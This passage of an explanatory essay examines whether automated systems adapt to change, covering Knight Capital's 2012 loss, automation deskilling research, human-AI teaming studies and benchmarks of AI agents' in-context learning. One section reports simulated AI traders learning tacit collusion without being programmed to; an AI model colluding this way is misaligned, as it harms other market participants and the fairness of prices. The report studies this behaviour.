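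Knight's loss came from a deployment error, and speed and missing controls made it much larger. The market had not changed in any way that mattered, so the cause was not a strategy that had stopped fitting the market or a bad interaction among similar programs. Staff were watching the whole time, but they had no procedure for disconnecting the router and no quick way to see what was wrong. The SEC noted that a second technician could have prevented the loss. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could also have prevented it.

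Knight was updating its software to suit a change at the exchange, and a firm that adapts quickly has more chances to make this kind of mistake. Knight had also missed a chance to learn from an earlier error. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send bad orders.

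The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the August loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. The firm merged with a competitor in 2013. The SEC (2013) announced that the firm's $12 million settlement resolved the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

### Ordinary days, and crashes before computers

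Crashes are a biased sample of automated trading, as famous closures are of automated factories. Most trading days are uneventful, and on those days the programs seem to help. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality and liquidity in normal conditions, more so for stocks than for bonds. It also noted studies in which some types of algorithmic trading made periods of stress worse.

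*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) uses the New York Stock Exchange's 2003 decision to automate its price quotes for a few stocks at a time. As each group switched, algorithmic trading increased and the cost of trading fell, especially for large companies' stocks. The timing suggests that algorithmic trading lowered the cost, since it is unlikely that algorithms had merely chosen stocks that were already cheap to trade.

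In foreign exchange, *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud et al., 2014) found that algorithms' trades were more alike than those of human traders. The same kind of similarity made August 2007 so damaging. Yet the study found no clear evidence that algorithmic trading made exchange rates more volatile, and prices became more consistent across currencies. Similar strategies may therefore be harmless most of the time and become dangerous mainly when their owners have borrowed heavily or must all sell at once.

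Human traders have panicked too. The Dow fell nearly 13 percent on October 28, 1929, and nearly 12 percent the next day, with no computers involved. Its fall of almost 23 percent on October 19, 1987, is a less clear example of human panic because many large investors were using "portfolio insurance", a formula for selling more as prices fell, so people were following a rule much like an algorithm's. Khandani and Lo group August 2007 with similar episodes going back to the Dutch tulip trade of 1637.

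Prices recovered within 36 minutes on May 6, 2010, while the Dow did not regain its 1929 peak until 1954. The 1929 crash was followed by a depression that reduced what companies were worth, whereas nothing about American companies had changed on the afternoon of the 2010 crash. The faster recovery is therefore not evidence that automated markets are much more adaptable.

Firms can also rewrite a trading strategy far faster than a factory can replace its equipment. The SEC approved the New York Stock Exchange's new program on July 3, 2012, and Knight was installing code for it by July 27, though it had probably started writing the code before the approval. That speed helps little in a crisis lasting 15 minutes, when a firm must rely on limits it chose beforehand. It helps much more when a strategy's returns fall gradually, but funds had years to respond to the falling returns before 2007,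 and the simulated returns suggest that many of them simply borrowed more.

Competition partly explains why funds did not reduce their borrowing before the crash. A fund that did so would have reported lower profits than its rivals and might have lost its investors long before the crash justified its caution. The market as a whole can still adapt, because investors move money out of crowded strategies after a disaster and back into them once returns improve. But this process works by letting individual firms fail, so it does little to help any particular firm survive.

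### Traders that learn

The programs in these three episodes followed rules that people had written. Newer programs can learn their own rules, which might remove the problem of nobody updating them. Researchers have begun to test how these newer programs behave, mostly in simulated markets.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), gave simulated traders private information about an asset and let them learn by trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. If they all trade aggressively, competition reduces their profits. The traders learned to hold back and earned more than they would have by competing, although they could not communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

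The traders reached this result in two ways. In markets with little random trading, each learned to hold back as long as prices suggested that the others were doing the same, and to trade aggressively for a while if prices moved too far, which worked somewhat like a threat. In markets with more random trading, they held back because they had learned badly, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

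A trading program that learns from its results can still settle on the less profitable strategy. In a simplified example, a cautious trade always earns 5, while an aggressive one earns 60 or loses 40 with equal chance, for an average of 10. If the program's first aggressive trade loses, it values aggressive trades at −40 and switches to cautious ones. Because cautious trades keep earning 5, it never tries another aggressive trade and never corrects its estimate. This is the old problem of refinement crowding out search. The program would also be slow to notice if aggressive trades became much more profitable, so the ability to learn doesn't guarantee adaptability unless something keeps the program experimenting.

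The evidence on herding is more encouraging. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory experiments with language models in place of people. Each participant had some private information about an asset and could see what earlier participants did. The models relied mostly on their own information and copied others less than people had. But they could be led to herd when the instructions explicitly told them to maximize profit, which is presumably what a trading firm would ask for.

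These experiments test whether a model copies other traders, but traders can also end up with similar positions without copying. The funds in August 2007 held similar portfolios without needing to copy each other, because they used similar data and methods. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) that firms relying on a small number of AI models could likewise take similar positions and react alike under stress. No event on the scale of the 2007 losses has yet tested that warning with language models.

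A trading agent may also be rigid because it follows its instructions. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) reports that language models in a simulated stock market consistently kept to the strategies they were given, whether those were to look for undervalued stocks, follow trends or supply liquidity. This consistency is useful to a firm that has chosen a good strategy. But if the market changes so that following trends loses money, an agent that keeps following them will go on losing money until somebody rewrites its instructions or lets the agent do so.

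## What do people add when conditions change, and when do they fail?

When a trading agent keeps following an outdated strategy, people have four separate jobs to do. A monitor notices the losses, an exception handler steps in, a process improver rewrites the agent's instructions, and a goal setter decides whether the firm should be in that market. Firms that automate often keep people mainly as monitors and exception handlers, and automation makes both jobs harder.

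### The hardest cases with the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why, using examples from process plants and aircraft cockpits. She describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The designer can't work out how to automate everything, so the operators are left with the rest, which is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

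Operators who take over from an automated system need skills that the system keeps them from practicing. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results.

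The operator also starts with too little information. Before automation, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over during an alarm has no time for this. Something is probably also wrong with the process already, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less.

Automation's damage to operators' skills can take a generation to appear. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were being monitored by operators who had once run the process by hand, and that their successors would never have done so. More reliable automation also gives people less practice, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses.

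### Monitors

People are bad at watching for rare events. According to research that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators write the readings in a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

A person also can't check in real time whether a fast computer is following its rules. A human monitor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and that judgment isn't worth much if the firm installed the computer because it made better decisions than a person. Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms have to monitor the computer, which leaves the problem of who notices when the alarms stop working.

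Operators who control a process by hand notice odd behavior in the readings they use, partly because they are doing the work. The same was true of the pump-plant operator who heard castings vibrate. A firm that automates the work and pays the operator only to watch loses much of that benefit.

### Taking over from a machine

Bainbridge's argument predicts that more automation improves performance in normal conditions but worsens it after a failure. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that Onnasch, Wickens and two co-workers published in 2014. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree is low if a system only gathers information, higher if it also interprets the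 information, and higher still if it chooses or carries out the action.

Across the experiments, the rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.51 when the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The trade-off was much steeper in experiments comparing software that informs people with software that chooses for them, at 0.68 and −0.90. People who still choose the action seem better prepared to take over when the automation fails.

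These correlations show how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the −0.90 comes from at most six of them. Most participants were students who did simplified tasks and had no long experience to lose.

Licensed nuclear operators in a full power-plant simulator did not show the same pattern. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) found that the operators' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and their performance after a failure got no worse. Wickens and colleagues objected that only a valve had failed, while the software guiding the operators kept working. They also noted that the study had few crews and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. They agreed that the effect's strength in real workplaces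 remains an open question.

A stuck valve is a change in the plant that the software can still help with, so more automation may leave people freer to deal with the problem. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe likewise found in a realistic study of railway signalling that more automation reduced the workload people reported, even during disruptions. The pump plant's switch to cast iron was different because it made the software's own decisions wrong, so the lumberjack effect is more likely to apply there.

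### Do people lose skills they stop using?

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers began using software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

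The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unassisted colonoscopies before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterward. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

Other changes might explain the decline. Science Media Centre España (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and that this workload could have caused the decline. If dependence on the software were the whole problem, detection should have returned to at least the original 28.4 percent when the software was on. Instead, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients with it on, though that difference could be chance. The doctors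 also found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

A larger study found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

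| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it arrived. But the estimate for experienced doctors is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

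The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. If so, the doctors had become less attentive but had not forgotten how to find adenomas. They could then recover during a long software failure, but might still miss more adenomas on its first day.

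A three-year Japanese study also found no decline in doctors' performance in unassisted colonoscopies, and those who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on that study, called the results reassuring but noted that the study covered one center and that some of its researchers had developed the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only one with direct evidence of doctors losing skills.

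Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Going ten years without doing a task is closer to Bainbridge's case than doing it with help on some days for three months.

Her worry about the next generation is that people will never acquire certain skills. The same article reports a randomized trial in which Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted engineers did especially badly on questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs when the assistant is wrong. But software can also teach people skills, as Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation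 of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Doctors trained with detection software later did better on quality measures when working independently, though the study had only six doctors.

### Exception handlers and the limits of a plan

Practice helps people handle known exceptions, but some situations exceed anything an organization has planned for. In *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018), David Woods, who studies how complex systems cope with surprise, says a system then needs graceful extensibility, the ability to extend what it can do when events push it past the range it was built for. Woods treats this as the opposite of brittleness. Every team or machine has a limited capacity to respond, and as that capacity runs low, it has to get more from its neighbors.

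In an invented example, an emergency department treats 20 patients an hour and has a waiting room for 30. After a train crash, 35 patients arrive each hour, so the queue grows by 15 an hour and fills the room in two hours. Off-duty staff need 90 minutes to get there. If the manager calls them within the first half hour, they arrive before the room is full. If she waits until it is full, more than 50 people will be waiting when the staff arrive.

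Software could make that telephone call, and might make it sooner. People contribute more when there is no list of extra capacity to call on, and somebody has to turn a corridor into a ward or persuade a clinic across the street to take the minor injuries. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that designers treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, although procedures and automation depend on that variation to fill gaps. Both arguments are theories about why such improvisation matters, and neither measures how much faster a staffed organization recovers.

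Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known firm to bring people back to handle exceptions. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight, which lowered quality. The company began recruiting remote workers so that customers could always speak to a person, starting with a two-person pilot.

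Klarna added people for customers who needed them, but it kept the assistant for the rest and expanded its use, though headlines called the change a reversal. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

Klarna's case is weak evidence about adaptability, since neither its market nor its customers had suddenly changed, but it suggests how a firm can misjudge exceptions. In 2024 Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. Average satisfaction can look fine even when the few difficult cases go badly, because most customers ask something simple.

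### Process improvers

The evidence is more favorable to people who change the process than to people who monitor a machine that almost never fails. In the factory studies, plants with problem-solving groups introduced new circuit boards faster, and Seiko's engineers constantly launched new watches on lines with hardly any operators.

Toyota went further and had people do some jobs by hand again. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that the company had set up about 100 workspaces in Japan for manual work, including one where workers hammered hot metal into crankshafts. Mitsuru Kawai, who led the effort and had about fifty years of experience, wanted workers to understand the process well enough to improve the machines. Workers who have only loaded parts and pressed buttons have little idea how to do that.

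Toyota applied lessons from the manual work to its automated lines. Bloomberg reported that one crankshaft line was 96 percent shorter than three years earlier and produced 10 percent less scrap. No comparable line without the manual work was available, so other improvements may explain some of the gains. Toyota still made nearly all its parts by machine. It used hand production as training, much like Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the process themselves for a short time each shift.

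Practice of this kind reduces output now but leads to better changes later. It makes the most sense where a firm expects to redesign its process often, and the least on a line that will make one part until the line is scrapped.

### Goal setters

Hardly any research isolates what people add by choosing goals, because experiments usually fix the goal in advance. Klarna is an example of people both failing and helping. They decided to put cost first, then changed that decision about 15 months after the assistant's launch. General Motors' board did much worse, as it kept approving robots after internal reports had shown they weren't closing the cost gap with Japan.

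Both cases suggest that goal setters add little adaptability unless information, including bad news, reaches them from below and somebody has the authority to act on it. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, likewise argue that detecting a problem in an AI system is of limited use if nobody is allowed to pause the system. They cite a study of 51 manufacturing teams in which members learned more from problems when they felt safe raising them. That finding is a correlation and concerns teams of people, but it fits GM's experience.

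### When people make the result worse

People can make things worse even when they are alert and well informed. Knight Capital's staff, for example, spread faulty trading code while trying to stop it. Bainbridge described an experiment in which computer help lowered performance because operators still made every decision themselves and then also had to check the computer's decisions. People are also too slow to stop some failures. Bainbridge wrote that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable.

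People also trust bad advice. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors were given a suggested diagnosis while interpreting chest X-rays. Wrong suggestions made them less accurate, whether they believed the advice came from software or from another doctor. In another experiment, with 199 participants, designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI recommendation reduced this problem, but people liked them less.

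The broadest evidence against adding people is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

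Those AI systems are now far out of date. If the pattern still holds, a human partner should lower performance on more tasks now that AI is better. In more recent studies, the benefit of pairing people with AI also depends on how skilled the person is and how the work is divided. The Norwegian software helped inexperienced doctors but not experienced ones. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average, but the quality of the best agents' work fell slightly.

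In MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast screening, software sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans, and two read the highest-risk ones. In results published in 2025, this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every scan, and it reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. The trial did not test software alone, so we can't tell from it whether the radiologists improved on the software.

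Nearly all these experiments measure performance under fairly stable conditions, where a human reviewer adds the least. Suppose a reviewer checks every decision a program makes and wrongly overrules 4 percent of the correct ones. The table shows how the share of correct final decisions depends on how many of the program's errors the reviewer fixes.

| Program alone | Reviewer fixes 60% of errors | Reviewer fixes 10% of errors |
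|---|---|---|
| 95% right (normal conditions) | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| 70% right (after a change) | 85.2% | 70.2% |

In normal conditions, even the good reviewer makes the results slightly worse, so a firm that ran an experiment then would correctly conclude that it should remove the job. After a change that makes the program wrong much more often, the same reviewer improves the results by 15 percentage points, but only if they still have the skill to recognize errors. A firm that keeps a reviewer for emergencies therefore also has to pay for practice, and may do better to have the reviewer step in only when signs suggest that conditions have changed.

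### Does replacing staff erode the ability to recover?

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that firms replacing people with AI are using up skills they will need later. Because AI's work looks as good as an expert's, managers conclude that it has replaced the expertise behind the work, and they hire fewer people, especially beginners. Output stays steady, but fewer people understand the firm's systems or are learning to. When something unfamiliar breaks, the firm finds that it has lost the capacity to recover.

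An invented example shows that the timing is plausible. A firm has 40 senior engineers. Each year 4 leave, and 4 juniors who have finished five years of training replace them. If the firm stops hiring juniors, those already in training keep the number of seniors at 40 for another five years, and the firm saves money with no visible harm. Then the number starts to fall by 10 percent a year. If the firm notices after one year and resumes hiring, it will be down to about 24 seniors before the first new recruits qualify.

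Rohde calls the paper a conceptual synthesis and presents no new data. The studies it draws on cover separate parts of the argument, such as errors in AI-written code and falling demand for work that AI can do. None compares how quickly firms recovered from a shock based on how many of their staff they had replaced. The closest real example is the US government's shortage of people who can maintain old software written in languages such as COBOL. It shows that lost expertise can be expensive to replace, but it doesn't involve AI.

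Its most concrete evidence, a 2025 trial by METR, is also becoming dated. Experienced programmers working on their own large projects took 19 percent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The trial shows that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. But it used tools from early 2025, before AI wrote most of the code at leading AI companies, and it measured the speed of ordinary work, not recovery from a failure.

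Rohde's argument also assumes that AI will remain unable to do the recovery work. The machines in Bainbridge's plants could not diagnose a fault their designers had missed, but Claude can now trace an unfamiliar failure in a computing cluster in about two hours, which makes the assumption less safe. If AI takes over more of that work, a firm could lose many of its experts and still recover quickly, provided the same failure doesn't also disable the AI.

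## Are AI agents as rigid as earlier automation?

The pump plant's scheduler and the mutual fund's selling algorithm both kept following a rule after the rule had stopped making sense, because only someone outside the system could change it. An AI agent can rewrite part of itself while it works, so whether it is as rigid as earlier automation depends on which part it can rewrite and whether it notices that the part needs rewriting.

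### What is fixed and what can change

| | Robot cell | Trading program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the owner to change | Arm, gripper, fixtures | Exchange connections | Model weights, training data |
| Staff can change between jobs | Part programs | Strategy, limits | Harness |
| Changes during the work | Which stored program runs | Prices, holdings and, in newer programs, learned rules | Context, memory files, code the agent writes, tools it finds |

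A model's weights are the billions of numbers that turn the text it reads into the text it writes. The developer sets them in training and normally doesn't change them afterward. An agent that has run a café for six months has the same weights as on its first day, and its training data still ends on the same date. But its context changes constantly, because that is all the text the model is currently processing, including its instructions, its past steps and their results.

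Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Δτ-Bench*, a test of agents whose tools keep changing, describe how an agent chooses its next action:

*aₜ* ~ *π*_θ(· | *hₜ*)

Here *aₜ* is the action at step *t*, *θ* is the weights and *hₜ* is everything the agent has observed so far. The model draws the action from a probability distribution *π* that depends on both *θ* and *hₜ*. Suppose the café's milk supplier writes that it will stop delivering on Mondays. The message becomes part of *hₜ*, and the agent learns from this context to order Monday's milk for delivery on Sunday, without any change to *θ*. A trading program also responds to new information, but only to the kinds its programmers planned for, so it can't use a letter about a dock strike.

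Context is limited, though, and when it fills up, the harness usually replaces the older text with a summary. If the summary leaves out the supplier's message, the agent will order milk for Monday again. A memory file prevents this only if the agent wrote the fact down and the harness shows it the file at the right time. Clearing the context doesn't reduce the agent's abilities, but it removes everything the agent has learned about the café.

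### Twelve hours of feedback

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures how much agents learn this way. It has 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and professional work. Agents spend at least 12 hours on each task, with no changes to their weights. They can test their work locally and submit it to a separate judge, which returns scores or comments.

Averaged over all the tasks, the best score an agent has reached by time *t* closely follows

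*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ/(1 + (*t*ₘᵢ*d*/*t*)^*β*),

where *S*ₘₐₓ is the highest score the agent is heading toward, *t*ₘᵢ*d* is the time it takes to get halfway there and *β* is how steep the climb is. Gains come quickly and then slow down. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

An agent with more time has more chances to get lucky, so the researchers checked whether experience itself helped. On 17 tasks, they gave Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour runs, of which they kept the best result. Each separate run started with no files, notes or context from earlier ones. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate runs scored 36.1, so keeping what the agent had learned added about 7 points.

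A second experiment isolated the effect of context window size. Two versions of the agent could keep the same files, but one had a window of 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and the other had a million. The agent with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Keeping files therefore did not fully make up for the smaller window, at least in the harness the researchers used.

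Agents are also getting better at this quickly. On 18 tasks where models started with similar scores, a model from April 2026 gained about eight times as much in the first two hours as one from September 2025. The researchers estimate that the overall trend is a doubling roughly every three months. A larger share of the newer models' attempts improved the result, so the progress did not come only from submitting more attempts.

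In one task, an agent had to reconstruct the first detection of gravitational waves from raw data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions clearly improved its best score. But unlike a robot cell, the agent revised its own method. It used the judge's feedback to find the weakest part of the analysis, concentrated on that part, and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0.

*EdgeBench* is strong evidence that an agent's behavior can change even when its weights are fixed. But its tasks stay the same for all 12 hours, and its main measure is the best score so far, which cannot fall. An agent recovering from a change also has to notice that its best solution has stopped working.

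### The case that agents escape the old rigidity

When the pump plant switched to cast iron, an AI agent could have read the camera's rejection reports and the tool-breakage log, and it would already have had general knowledge about machining iron. It could have stopped releasing jobs, looked up safer cutting speeds, rewritten the cutting program and asked the foundry about the castings. It could not have widened a gripper, but a lot of the work that kept the plant idle was noticing, reading and rewriting. A language model can at least attempt all of that without an engineer having planned for cast iron.

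Software is also easy to copy. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay from January 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people focus too much on how intelligent each AI will be and overlook what a firm could do by copying its workers. A firm could duplicate its best engineer, or a whole team that works well together, as many times as it could pay for the computing. A central AI could send out specialized copies of itself and learn from everything they saw. A successful firm could also copy itself, which human firms do badly because their culture and unwritten knowledge are hard to copy.

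If this happened, a solution found on one machine would reach every other machine at once, and a firm that needed a new skill would not have to recruit or train anybody. But Patel is writing about future systems that can do almost anything a person can, and is only 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Today's agents can share notes, but a firm's agents do not routinely merge what they have learned into one set of weights.

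Patel also argues that even with very capable AI, a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which in a market economy comes from profits and losses. A firm that grows too large may keep getting better at pursuing plans that no longer fit its market. Copying a solution spreads it quickly but doesn't show that it is right.

The consultancy BCG makes a similar case about an "AI-only firm", with an AI chief executive and no human employees, though it acknowledges that no such firm exists yet. It projects that the firm would add or remove agents as demand changes, set strategy weekly instead of annually, and carry out the chief executive's decisions instantly "with perfect alignment and zero resistance". BCG also lists obstacles, including coordination among agents, memory, and dealing with outsiders and the physical world. Another obstacle is that no country recognizes an AI as a legal person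 who can sign contracts.

Having no resistance to change is not obviously an advantage. In March's simulation, organizations ended up knowing less when their members agreed too quickly. Resistance wastes time when the chief executive is right, but it may also be the first sign of a mistake.

Weekly strategy has another difficulty, which an invented example can show. Suppose the best price for a product rises by *d* every week, and each week's sales give an estimate of it with a random error of variance *σ*². A firm sets next week's price by averaging the estimates from the last *n* weeks. Its expected squared error is

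*σ*²/*n* + *d*²(*n* + 1)²/4.

The first term is the error from noise, which shrinks as the firm averages more weeks. The second is the error from relying on old data. With *d* = 1 and *σ*² = 100, a firm that uses only the latest week has an expected squared error of 101, compared with about 29 for one that averages six weeks and about 51 for one that averages twelve. All three firms can change their prices instantly, but the one that uses only the latest week does worst because it mistakes random variation for a change in the market.

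An AI-only firm could reduce the noise by testing many prices at once, and BCG imagines it constantly running simulations to do this. But simulations help only if the simulated customers behave like real ones, which is least certain just after the market has changed.

### Forecasting new events

Patel and BCG assume that agents can understand situations that were not in their training data. Forecasting contests test this directly, because a model can't have memorized events that happened after its training ended. The forecasting site Metaculus asks questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in the next quarter. Developers enter bots that look up information and submit probabilities, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions.

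Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question that summer, a statistical tie (*p* = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion on a different set of questions in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although it last collected human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

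Agents that could only repeat what they learned in training would be unlikely to tie with professionals. Some people still have an edge, though, since four of the ten professionals each beat every bot in the summer contest. Using more bots did not help either, as a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question. A firm therefore probably can't match a good agent by running many copies of a mediocre one.

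After an earlier contest, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers and concluded that when everyone uses leading models, differences in the software around them (the harness) matter much more. This is encouraging for adaptability because a firm can change its harness far more easily than a model's weights.

But in a forecasting contest, someone has already decided that Tesla's deliveries matter, written a precise question and set a deadline. A firm whose market is changing may not know that there is a question to ask.

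### Agents that did not update

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation by letting agents decide when to revise their forecasts. The agents received 330 questions about events from January to March 2026. Each simulated day added new articles from a stored news collection, and the agents could search them, change any forecast or move on to the next day.

In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen agents submitted forecasts on the first day and then kept advancing the calendar, so the researchers had to add instructions encouraging them to update. GLM 5.1 revised its forecasts least often and did poorly. These agents had access to the news but did not act on it, much as Knight Capital's staff did not act on the e-mails about its faulty router.

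The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, gave its highest probability to the correct answer on 25 percent of the questions. The questions had no list of options and the researchers had removed the easy ones, so this result is better than it sounds. The agent's forecasts sometimes moved before people's did, as measured by prices on the prediction market Polymarket, but they lagged the market on the choice of Nepal's prime minister.

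Several agents would have scored better by making no forecasts. For each question, the score is 1 − Σ(*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the probability the agent gave an answer and *x* is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Making no forecast scores 0. An agent that gives 60 percent to a wrong answer and 20 percent to the right one also scores 1 − (0.6² + 0.8²) = 0, and any more confidence in the wrong answer would make its score negative.

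Some of this overconfidence came from the agents' own notes. Goel and colleagues saw agents treat explanations and lessons they had written earlier as established facts and make confident mistakes as a result. An agent can therefore develop a habit from what it stores in memory, even if its weights don't change.

The researchers' own harness, with forecasting advice and a required step for updating memory, improved the weaker agents' results. Qwen3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1 improved substantially over the three months only in that harness. Their failure to adapt in the standard harnesses was therefore partly a management problem. The models could update, but nothing in their setup made them do it regularly.

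### When the tools change

Other researchers have tested agents by changing their tools. Businesses often face this problem, for example when a supplier redesigns its ordering system or a department replaces its database.

Some agents keep using a tool's old name out of habit. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) gives examples in which researchers renamed a tool after training. A model trained to imitate example solutions tended to use the old name, even when its instructions gave the new one. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, sometimes used the new name straight away but sometimes made the same mistake. The training method seems to affect how strong the habit is without eliminating it.

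*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. It gives agents 28 tools for jobs such as reading files and checking a network, but the tools have meaningless names, so an agent must try each one to learn what it does. Each episode has five consecutive tasks, and the agent must solve all five to complete it. To make episodes more difficult, the researchers can reassign a quarter of the names between tasks, make 15 percent of valid calls fail at random, or require the agent to finish certain sequences within ten steps.

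| Share of episodes completed | Average of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool names | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Meaningless names | 32% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| … and names reassigned | 23% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| … and random failures | 26% | 100% | 85% | 5% |
| … and time limits | 19% | 70% | 65% | 5% |
| … and all three | 3% | 0% | 25% | 0% |

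Most of the fall from 93 to 3 percent happened before the names were reassigned, so it mostly doesn't show that agents cope badly with change. Removing the meaningful names cut the average to 32 percent, because many models had been relying on what they already knew about tools with names like "read file". Reassigning the names lowered the average by only 9 more points.

Claude Sonnet 5 comes closest to the definition of brittleness. It completed every episode when names changed or calls failed at random, but none when all three complications were combined. Even then, it solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks. Each condition had only 20 episodes, so the difference between Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the last row is five episodes.

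The way the agents recovered helps explain the drop. After names moved, an agent could find the right tool again in a few calls. Suppose it calls the name that used to read files and gets a network result instead. It knows from earlier results which name the network tool used to have, so it tries that name next and continues in the same way. The researchers had moved seven names around in a circle, so the agent reaches the file reader after at most six extra calls. Each task needs four tools, and the chance that at least one of them has moved is about 71 percent. The expected number of extra calls is therefore about 0.71 × 6 = 4.25 per change, or 17 over the four changes in an episode.

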